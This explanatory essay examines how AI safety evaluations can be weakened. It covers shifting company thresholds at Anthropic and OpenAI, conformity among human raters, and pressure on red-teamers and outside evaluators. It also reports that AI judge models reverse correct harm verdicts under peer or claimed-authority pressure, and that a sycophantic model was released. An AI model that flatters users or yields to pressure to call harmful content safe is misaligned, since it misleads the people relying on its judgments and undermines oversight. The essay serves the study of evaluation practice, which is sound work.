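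Psychologists have a stricter version, the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. This comparison has confounders too, because more than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. Among the registered reports that tested something new, the figure was still only 50%. The gap also combines two effects, because registered reports prevent both selective analysis and the withholding of studies with unwelcome results. A company that wants both benefits has to commit to reporting every test it runs.

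Publishing a plan doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 pre-registered studies from one leading psychology journal against their plans. Twenty-five departed from the plan, and of these only one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none. Readers who saw the journal's pre-registration badge and didn't look up the plan would have trusted these studies more than they deserved. An AI developer's unpublished plan would be even harder to check, which is a reason to give an outside evaluator a copy.

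Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) object in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that fixing a poor test in advance doesn't make it a good one. This objection is especially strong for AI, because a developer usually hopes to find no dangerous capability and can get that result by barely trying. A drug company, by contrast, usually hopes to find an effect, which sloppy or selective analysis can produce. An AI team could pre-register a trial with six participants and no work on the prompts, follow the plan exactly and find nothing. The record should therefore include the effort made to elicit the capability, along with a rule that an inconclusive trial doesn't count as reassurance.

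### Anthropic's move from fixed tests to a staff survey

AI companies' safety frameworks resemble pre-registration because they name thresholds before the next model exists. The first version of Anthropic's framework, from 2023, also specified the tests. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the prespecified tests in October 2024. Its staff must instead make a positive case that a model is far enough from each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that predefined tests can miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance.

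Anthropic also published a short list of its own deviations on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests weren't designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. This was unusually open by the standard of the psychology studies. But one of the two lessons Anthropic drew was that the policy needed more flexibility, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

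Opus 4.6 is an example of how hard it is to judge a model without fixed tests. One threshold then in force was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, and it reported in the system card that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. It then concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, relying mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had also surveyed staff as part of its autonomy tests for the previous model, Opus 4.5.

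The system card stated that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher, now or with the improvements expected soon. METR, the outside evaluator, saw the questions and learned how Anthropic had reached that result. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five people at first gave an answer other than "unlikely within 3 months", where the form defined "unlikely" as a chance below 50%. Anthropic messaged those five directly and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR (2026) pointed out that one of them never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic counted this as a no.

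Checking whether people understood a question is good practice, but Anthropic checked only the answers that implied more risk. If two of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out. A message from the team running the survey may put more pressure on an employee than a form does. METR called this a minor issue and had no reason to think the messages had put much pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of them. Like Asch's subjects, the employees might not have noticed how much they yielded to pressure.

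The answer options were a more serious weakness, because sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have given the same answers as sixteen who each saw a 1% chance. The wording also favored the answer that the model could not replace a researcher. The title named the stricter safety level that the survey would help rule in or out, and a table heading asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff can judge well how much AI helps their work, because developers in one of its earlier experiments had judged this badly. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

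Pre-registration would have prevented most of these problems with little effort. Anthropic could have chosen neutral wording in advance, let people enter any percentage, sent everyone the same follow-up question, and published the answers from before and after the follow-up. It could also have told respondents how much extra tooling to assume. Some thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with powerful enough tools, and in one test an experimental set-up more than doubled the model's performance.

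Anthropic had one good rule for an ambiguous result. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, although its policy required one only for models above the threshold. It therefore wrote a report for Opus 4.6 despite concluding that the model was below the threshold, so a wrong answer in the survey mattered less.

### "Observe or expect": a threshold met by forecast

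Anthropic later replaced the entry-level-researcher test with a broader threshold for automated research. Under the current policy, models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic can "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the previous pace, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally become 9 times better in a year, by a measure combining computing power and efficiency, they would have to become 81 times better in a year.

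Anthropic adjusted this definition twice within five months. In April 2026 it clarified that the pace of improvement has to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough. In July it decided that the threshold wouldn't be met if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. The company admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

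The July change has a sensible rationale, but its timing shows why revisions need a log. It took effect on 8 July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the next report, judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could see its own data when it narrowed the definition. Nothing suggests that it did so to avoid crossing the threshold, but outsiders can't rule that out. If a log recorded who proposed the change, what they had seen and how the models would have fared under the old wording, outsiders could check.

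In the August report, Anthropic stated that it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE quoted it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Both statements are accurate, but the public one doesn't show how close the estimate was to 2. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded on 6 November from METR's public findings and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had by then crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that investigation. Experts could disagree partly because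 Anthropic had not specified which measure to use or whether an uncertain estimate of 1.97 counts as 2.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. One day earlier, it had said in the system card for the new Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card concerned one model and the filing concerned the company's future progress.

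Including "expect" in the rule has a clear advantage, because progress can be measured only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had in the past failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But an expectation is easier to influence than a measurement, and a company under pressure could put off crossing the threshold by expecting less. Anthropic's filing didn't give the size of the acceleration it expects, when it expects it or from which models, so nobody outside the company can later check whether the forecast was right. A dated forecast with a number, held by an outside evaluator if it is secret, would solve that problem.

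Anthropic did not loosen the definition before declaring the threshold met, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December. The company's obligations are now less clear. It had published plans for stronger security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and reports with outside review. It had also promised to delay development and deployment as needed if it had, or would soon have, a "highly capable" model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. The policy defines such a model as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. When the company meets that threshold through a forecast about several models, it isn't obvious which model the promise covers. Anthropic said in November that it was still evaluating the implications.

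### OpenAI's clause on rivals and the Astra decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines fixed tests with discretion. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to signal that a model may have reached a dangerous level. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. This discretion lets the group take seriously a danger that the tests missed, but the group can also use it to explain away a score that crossed a threshold.

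The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported a range of reactions. The critic Gary Marcus said the clause signalled that none of OpenAI's safety promises were "carved in stone". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies changing their standards as AI systems approach particular risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for reducing its commitments but was glad it had updated the framework.

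As pre-registration, the clause is better than an unwritten exception because a reviewer can check whether OpenAI has confirmed the rival's release and made its announcement. But OpenAI would also have to judge whether the extra risk is "meaningful", just when the rival's release had put it under the most commercial pressure. A numerical limit, or a requirement that an outside evaluator agree, would make the condition harder to interpret loosely.

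OpenAI's "Critical" level was a harder test of the framework, which requires the company to halt development of any model that reaches that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI had not specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it announced that it was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI had also paused some model work and was rewriting the framework. OpenAI has since released models in the Astra line, including GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

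The decision shows that a threshold can restrain a company even when the evidence is uncertain. OpenAI chose the cautious reading and treated "we cannot rule it out" as a reason to act. But the framework doesn't define how sure the company has to be that a model has reached the Critical level, which calls for a halt, or that it will reach it, which calls for additional safeguards. OpenAI had to decide how to handle this uncertainty after it arose, with a finished or nearly finished product at stake. It was also rewriting the rule before the planned release of the model that had prompted the question.

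### How much flexibility developers need

The developers' reasons for flexibility are strong where they concern measurement. Models outgrow tests within months, as the benchmarks for Opus 4.6 showed. OpenAI treats the result of any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It also told Axios that most of its framework dated to 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Anthropic found that its three-month schedule led teams to run frequent evaluations instead of better ones. A company that had to keep every old test would waste effort and might miss a danger the tests' designers never imagined.

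Pre-registration still lets a team change its tests. The team can add tests at any time, as long as it also reports the ones it planned. It can replace a broken test if it logs the reason and, where possible, runs the old one too. Medical researchers may likewise analyse outcomes they didn't plan to, provided they label those analyses as unplanned.

Competition is a different kind of reason because it has nothing to do with how well a test works. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped its safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world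 may be less safe. That may be right, but a rival's progress doesn't make a model any less dangerous, so a company that relies on this argument should leave the danger score alone and record competition separately, as its reason for accepting the risk. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring extra analysis and approval from above the chief executive when the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

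When a company revises its thresholds matters more than how often. It can rewrite them every few months without tailoring them to a model's results if each new version applies only to models it has not yet tested. For a model already under review, it can report the result under both the old rule and the new one. If OpenAI had done this with Astra, a reviewer who thought the old rule required a halt could have pointed to a published result, without having to accuse colleagues of changing the rule to suit the launch.

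## Collecting ratings from human raters

Even with a locked test plan, the results depend on the people who score the model's answers. Developers also train models on such scores, so a rater who copies a colleague can affect both what a model learns and how safe it later appears. Companies check ratings largely by comparing raters with each other, which gives raters a reason to report the answer they expect others to give. Most of the evidence below comes from people who label data for AI systems, but much of it concerns images or short texts, and little concerns judgments about danger.

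### From guidelines to a final label

A project usually begins with a written guideline that tells raters, for example, what counts as a harmful answer. Raters practise on a few items and then start on the real ones. The company gives some or all items to two or more raters and calculates how often they agree. When they disagree, the company may take a majority vote, average the scores, ask the raters to discuss the item or have someone else decide, which is called adjudication.

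*VideoScore2* (2025), a project on judging AI-generated videos, combines these steps. Its 15 raters trained on rounds of 30 to 50 videos, with feedback from reviewers. Auditors then checked 10–20% of the work, and raters whose work was inconsistent had to revise their scores. In two trials of 30 videos, the raters' scores were within one point of each other on 80–97% of videos, which the project presents as a sign of good reliability. But having to revise scores also teaches raters which scores the auditors will accept.

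A rater can gain by matching others at every step:

| Step | Reason to match others |
|---|---|
| Practice rounds | Feedback shows which answers the client accepts |
| Duplicate ratings | Two matching answers usually end the check, even if both are wrong |
| Agreement score | A rater who often differs looks careless |
| Consensus meeting | The meeting ends when someone gives way |
| Adjudication | A rater who is often overruled looks unreliable |
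| Pay and access to work | A client who rejects the answer may refuse to pay or offer no more work |

Published research often leaves out the details a reader would need to judge these pressures. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. For 90% of tasks, the papers stated how raters were recruited, but they described training for only 19% and released the guidelines for 34%. They also often left out how disagreements between raters were settled. Missing details don't prove that a team skipped a step, and companies' private projects may differ.

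### Clients, managers and consensus meetings

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two image-labelling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and interviewed 24 people in the industry. When raters in Sofia labelled damage to cars inconsistently, a manager called them in for "alignment meetings". The company's founder said the aim was "the standardization of everyone's understanding". In Buenos Aires, a question the raters couldn't settle went to a reviewer, then a team leader, then the quality department and finally the client. One reviewer was certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, then concluded she had "been wrong all along". At both companies, people defined quality as doing what the client expects.

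This is reasonable for some questions, such as where a scratch on a car door ends, because the answer depends partly on what the client wants to use the label for. But the Sofia company handled a project on faces the same way. Raters assigned an age group, sex and ethnicity to people in photographs, found the labels obvious, and asked the project manager no questions. Miceli and colleagues found that raters mostly didn't feel the client's categories were imposed on them, so a survey asking whether they felt pressured could miss this kind of influence. When raters judge a model's safety, the client is usually the model's developer, which hopes they will find little harm.

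Other raters receive open threats. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) quotes instructions that tell workers to give carefully considered and accurate responses or be banned from the job. It argues that "accurate" in such messages means whatever the client believes to be true. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) reports interviews with 25 data labellers in India, who described enormous pressure to meet unrealistic deadlines set by people above them. Raters working to such deadlines have little reason to spend time defending an unusual answer.

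The most direct testimony about raters pressing each other appeared in the Guardian in September 2025. A worker said that in consensus meetings, where two of Google's contracted raters settle their differences, the more domineering rater got the other to change their answers. Google replied, as quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that raters provide outside feedback on its products and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". That reply doesn't address what happens in the meetings. Google also said the ratings help it measure how well its systems work, and pressure in a meeting would distort that measurement even if no model were trained on the ratings.

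One worker's account is weak evidence of how common this is. The Nation (2025) reported an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. Workers who talk to a newspaper may also have had worse experiences than their colleagues. The account doesn't show whether the answers were right before they were changed. A contractor could find out by saving each rater's answers from before and after the meetings and comparing them.

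### The cost of letting the forceful rater win

Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply contains usable instructions for making a poison. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items, and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They disagree on the remaining 32%, where exactly one of them is right.

If the right answer wins a share q of the disputes, the final accuracy is

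64% + 32% × q

If one forceful rater always wins, that rater is right in half of the disputes, so q is 0.5 and the accuracy is 80%, the same as if the disputes were settled by tossing a coin. The company has paid two people and got the accuracy of one, but its records show 100% agreement. A third rater of the same skill who judges the disputed items without seeing the earlier answers is right on 80% of them, which raises the accuracy to 64% + 25.6% = 89.6%.

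| How the company settles disputes | Right answer wins | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The forceful rater always wins | 50% | 80% |
| A third rater copies the forceful one half the time | 65% | 84.8% |
| The two raters discuss, and the better case usually wins | 70% | 86.4% |
| A third rater judges blind | 80% | 89.6% |

Discussion between the two raters settles disputes more accurately than a blind third rater only if the rater who is right prevails in more than four disputes out of five. Using a third rater also adds little work. For 1,000 items, the company needs 320 extra labels, 16% more than the 2,000 it already has, and each takes the time of one person rather than the two needed for a meeting.

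Real gains would probably be smaller. Raters tend to disagree about hard items, so a third person may be right on only 60% of them, which would make overall accuracy 83.2%. Adjudicating disputes also doesn't correct items on which both raters made the same mistake, and these will be more than 4% of all items if both raters find the same ones confusing.

### Agreement scores and the removal of dissenters

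Companies and researchers usually report agreement after correcting for chance, since two people guessing yes or no will often match. The usual score is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. Suppose half of the items deserve a yes, and each rater is right with probability p whichever answer is correct. Chance agreement is then 0.5, and the score for two independent raters works out as

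(2p − 1)²

Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time get an agreement score of 0.36. Many projects aim for at least 0.6, which independent raters reach only if they are each right about 89% of the time. If one of the 80% raters copies the other, their score is 1. A project manager who goes by the score would reject the independent pair and accept the pair with a copyist, although the independent pair's labels contain more information.

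Some projects raise the agreement score by removing raters. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), on how long everyday activities last, collected five human answers per task and filtered them until agreement was "substantial", which it defines as at least 0.6. It estimated each worker's competence statistically and discarded all the answers of the lowest-scoring worker. It also recruited only workers whose past clients had approved more than 95% of their work, so workers who wanted such jobs had to keep rejections under 5%.

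A filter like this removes people who click at random, but it can also remove someone who notices what the others miss, because the method has no answer key and infers competence largely from how the workers' answers fit together. Munir and colleagues point out in their review that statistical measures of agreement push projects towards removing raters or labels that differ from the rest.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), in which graduates judged material in their own subjects, shows how to limit the damage that excluding raters can do. A separate team, behind an information barrier from the researchers whose measure was being tested, could exclude raters for low agreement with others or for failing attention checks. It excluded one person. When the researchers put that person's 14 reviews back, the main result changed from 72.4% to 72.3%. Any project can report such a comparison,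 and a large difference would indicate that the exclusions had shaped the result.

Agreement scores can't detect an error that all raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could cause such an error by shifting many raters' preferences in the same direction. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no new data. If they are right, a project with exhausted raters could have high agreement scores and still collect biased ratings.

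### Labels that an AI system fills in first

Many projects now ask raters to check a label that an AI system has suggested. If several raters see the same suggestion, they can all follow it even if they never speak to each other.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how suggestions from the language model GPT-4 changed the themes that 410 crowd-workers assigned to excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Majorities chose 40% of GPT-4's themes when workers saw no suggestions and 81–87% when they did, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. All five workers chose only 8% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions, but 38% when the screen had already highlighted them. The suggestions made workers more confident but didn't make them faster.

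These labels then made the model look better. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false themes, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its text suggestions. Themes are partly a matter of opinion, so some of the suggestions may have improved on the workers' first thoughts. But a developer can't use labels that its model has influenced as an independent test of that model. If a model underrates a danger and raters see its rating first, the raters' agreement could hide the mistake.

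Paying for accuracy may not solve this. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked emissions figures taken from company reports. Researchers presented the figures as an AI's work and deliberately introduced errors into some of them. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Participants who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Overall, participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as wrong digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules. Safety judgments depend heavily on that kind of understanding.

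### A procedure that keeps the first answer

A company can protect raters' independence with changes to its labelling software and its contracts.

1. Each rater works alone and enters a label with a short reason. The software seals both before it shows the rater anyone else's answer or an AI suggestion.
2. When two labels differ, the software sends the item to a third rater, who sees the guideline but no earlier labels, names or AI suggestions. It mixes in some items on which the raters agreed, so that the third rater can't tell which are in dispute and the company has a chance of finding shared errors.
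3. The company keeps every original label beside the final one. If anyone changes an answer later, the record shows who changed it, when and why.
4. The developer trains the model on the original spread of answers as well as the final label.
5. The company pays for time or completed work and doesn't tie pay, bonuses or dismissal to how often a rater matches the majority.

Raters can still benefit from AI without losing their own judgments if they answer before seeing its output. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), on identifying speakers' attributes from text, annotators saw the language models' answers only after making their own judgments. An expert then reviewed the disputed items. In several cases, a model had caught something the annotators had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggested the speaker was vegetarian.

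Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a similar procedure to check their language model's work, but had annotators discuss their differences before adjudication. Two people labelled each task independently, and a third stepped in if they couldn't agree after discussion. The 12 annotators included professors, doctoral students and master's students, so a junior person may sometimes have had to argue with a senior one. The team kept the labels from before the discussions, so it could report that the annotators had originally agreed on 79% of entries, which the final labels alone would not have shown.

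The fourth step matters because of how developers turn preferences into a training signal. A common method gives each answer a reward score and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If three out of five raters prefer A to B, the gap in reward that fits their votes is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If 95 out of 100 prefer A, the gap is about 2.9. If the five raters meet and the two who preferred B switch to A, no finite gap fits the votes. Training then widens the gap until some other setting stops it, so the model learns a strong preference from what was nearly a tie.

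Developers often train on the majority's label and filter out or give less weight to items on which raters disagree strongly, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They also warn that some disagreement is noise from people who have no real opinion on the question. A company can partly separate this noise from real disagreement by giving raters the same item again weeks later, since someone who gives the same unpopular answer twice probably means it.

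Repeated items also help with the fifth step, because a company that stops rewarding agreement needs another way to catch careless work. It can mix in items with known answers too. Neither check penalises a rater for disagreeing with colleagues, provided the known answers are facts and not the client's opinions. But a rater who consistently misreads the guideline will pass the repetition check, so someone still has to read the raters' reasons.

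The full procedure costs more than collecting one label per item, so small projects may have to reserve it for judgments about serious harm. It also can't protect raters from a biased guideline or an impossible deadline.

### Paying raters when nobody knows the answer

The questions that matter most, such as which of two replies to a suicidal user is better, rarely have known answers. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for such cases. It bases each rater's pay on other raters' reports, but is designed to make honesty more profitable than guessing the popular answer. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the idea in 2005.

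In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a version that is easy to calculate. A rater earns a point for matching a colleague on the same item and loses a point if their answers on two unrelated items match. Someone who always says "safe" will also match others on unrelated items, so they gain nothing. For the two raters who are each right 80% of the time, when half the items deserve a yes, the average payment per item is as follows.

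| What both raters do | Match on same item | Match on unrelated items | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always say "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Answer at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Follow a shared cue | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The last row shows the main weakness. If half of the answers are long, and both raters call every long answer "harmful" and every short one "safe", they earn almost three times as much as they would by reading the answers. They could coordinate just as well by following an AI suggestion that both of them see, or by privately discussing each item. Peer prediction works only if raters have no easier way to coordinate than reading the answers, so it can't replace sealed labels.

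The formula can also underpay an expert. Suppose a chemist correctly flags a recipe as dangerous, but only one in five of the other raters recognises the danger. She matches a colleague on that recipe 20% of the time and on unrelated items 50% of the time, so her honest answer earns −0.3 on average. She may do well over a whole project if her colleagues are usually right, but she loses money on the items for which the company needs her. The formula is also hard to explain to people who depend on the pay, and a rater who doesn't understand it may guess what others will say. For safety work, a plain hourly wage with separate checks is probably better.

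### When raters should talk to each other

A third opinion doesn't help if the guideline doesn't cover the question. Miceli and colleagues watched a team in Buenos Aires count vehicles at a petrol station without fixed categories. The team had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. Any number of blind raters could have disagreed about this, because the answers depended on how the categories should be defined.

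Kunilovskaya and colleagues had the same problem and held long group discussions during their pilot phase to refine their categories. Their annotators still disagreed later, most of all about entries that required interpretation, such as whether a paper's raters were experts.

Discussion can also bring out knowledge that a label doesn't capture. Munir and colleagues cite a study of conflict zones in which raters disagreed about hate speech in up to 71% of cases, and local experts had to talk through the context to settle the disagreements.

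A company can use the raters' written reasons to tell which kind of disagreement it has. If both raters noticed the same features but drew different conclusions, the guideline probably needs a clearer rule. A moderator can discuss the rule with the group, preferably using examples other than the disputed item, and write down the decision. The raters then relabel the affected items alone. If only one rater noticed something, the company can show that observation to a new adjudicator, without the rater's name or a vote count, after the adjudicator has submitted a first answer. The adjudicator can then judge the observation on its merits, without pressure from a domineering colleague.

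### AI judges as a replacement

Replacing human raters with a panel of AI models may not remove social pressure, even though no contract is at stake for a model. In August 2026 experiments by Hu and Qu, such a panel wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless items when the models judged each item with no peers present. The rate rose to 43% when the models were asked again with silent peers present, and to 100% when the peers were wrong.

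The models mostly kept their verdicts when peers called harmful content safe, but some reversed them when a claimed senior authority did so. One model reversed 99% of its correct verdicts, another reversed 76%, and two reversed none. Pressure to call harmful content safe is the kind a release team should worry about, because a summary that begins with a senior manager's favourable opinion could have the same effect.

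The researchers wrote the lines attributed to the peers and the authority, so the experiment doesn't show how models behave in a live debate. The six models were also small by current standards. Hu and Qu tested four OpenAI models too, and the results varied widely. GPT-4.1-mini switched to the peers' wrong label on 8–20% of the harmless items it had first judged correctly, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so on 12–58%. A company therefore can't assume a newer model will be more independent.

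Telling a model to resist pressure can also make it resist valid corrections. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 models on factual questions in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. When a group unanimously gave a wrong answer, the models abandoned 23% of their correct answers on a broad multiple-choice test and 71% on a test of factual recall. The strongest published remedy, a prompt called Reflection, helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on the multiple-choice test, but made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction from peers who were right. Only step-by-step reasoning improved both resistance to wrong answers and acceptance of right ones. It did so only on subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer themselves, which isn't possible for many safety judgments.

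Keeping the judges apart is a better remedy, and it is easier with models than with people. A developer can run each model in a fresh session with the item and the guideline but no other judge's verdict. It can also rerun the item with a colleague's opinion added and measure how much the verdict changes, whereas a human rater can't forget what she has heard. But separate sessions don't make the models' errors independent. Kohli's nine models had no access to each other's answers and were still equivalent to only about two independent judges.

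Selecting AI judges by agreement can make this worse. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* dropped two models that had low agreement with the others. The two models with the highest scores were both from Google's Gemini family, and may have agreed partly because they had similar training. Before dropping an AI judge for disagreeing, a company should have people who haven't seen any of the models' verdicts check a sample of the disputed items.

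## Protecting red-teamers and outside evaluators

Unlike raters, who judge answers that someone else has selected, red-teamers and outside evaluators choose what to try on a model and when to stop, so pressure can weaken their work before they have found anything. Employees depend on the developer for their jobs, contractors for their next contract, and outside evaluators for access to the model, and all of them usually need permission to publish. The evidence about AI testers consists of press reports, interviews and evaluators' own disclosures, but researchers have run an experiment on a comparable problem among pollution auditors in India.

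### Ways of softening a finding

A tester under pressure can make fewer attempts, rate a finding as less severe, describe it more mildly or not report it. The public evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

| What the tester does | What makes it possible | Evidence from AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Makes fewer attempts | The employer sets the schedule and the developer decides how long access lasts | Documented in interviews and press reports |
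| Gives a lower severity grade | The launch team or client sees the grade and can argue with it | Plausible, but the good evidence comes from other industries |
| Uses milder wording | The developer may edit the text | The editing right is documented, but harmful edits are not |
| Keeps quiet | The developer controls publication or future access | Documented for supporting evidence, less so for conclusions |

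Fewer attempts are the hardest to notice, because the final report can be true in every word. Take a trick that gets dangerous instructions out of a model once in 200 tries. The chance that n independent tries find it is

1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ

which is 95% for 600 tries and 39% for 100. A team that stops at 100 will probably write that it found nothing, and it will be telling the truth. If the report gives the number of tries, readers can work out how little that means. When n independent tries all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 600 failures rule out rates above 0.5%, while 100 failures rule out only rates above 3%. Real red-teamers learn as they go, so their later tries tend to be better than their first ones, and losing the last week of a test may cost more than these figures suggest.

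Ren and colleagues' interviews in China show how an organisation can influence red-teaming without asking anyone to lie. In one case a boss suggested letting the defending team win, and in another, leaders ordered a red team to stop its attacks. Both interventions changed what the testers did next, and neither required changing a written finding. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?*, argue more generally that red-teaming should be studied as labour, including who does it, under what arrangements and whose values define a harm. Established practice gives testers little protection. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found no agreement among published exercises on what red-teaming should cover or how to report it, so a tester who leaves out the number of attempts breaks no rule.

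Developers also have leverage over outside evaluators because they control access to their systems. A commenter from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote under the blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that it was up to individual labs to arrange testing before release. An evaluator in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs. In at least one documented case, a tester lost access after exposing a problem, though nobody had hired him. In January 2024, the critic Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen reported in IEEE Spectrum that the image-generation company Midjourney had banned Southen after he showed its system reproducing scenes from films.

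Softened wording is harder to document because outsiders rarely see a first draft. METR (2026) drafted the summary of its Mythos 5.1 tests for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this process, but readers still can't tell whether Anthropic corrected mistakes, softened a judgment or changed nothing.

### Compressed testing at OpenAI

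The best-known accounts of shortened testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some of the company's safety staff had felt pressured to rush through a new testing protocol so that GPT-4o could launch in May. The company had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, said the tests had taken one week. This person thought that was enough time but conceded that the schedule was squeezed and that this was not the best way to do the tests. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

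In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into that testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and its head of safety systems said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Later that month METR reported that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time, with only simple supporting software, and that more effort might have brought out higher performance.

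OpenAI's reply is partly convincing. A script can run thousands of known attacks overnight, so testing can take less time without covering less. But automated tests mostly repeat what someone has already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester described something people found by spending weeks with an unfamiliar model. Most of the people who complained were anonymous, and neither article showed that OpenAI had missed a particular danger because of the shorter schedule. The articles do show that launch dates limited testing, which the preparedness team member admitted. Even when testers raise a concern in time, the company may release the model anyway, as OpenAI did in 2025 with a sycophantic model that some testers had misgivings about.

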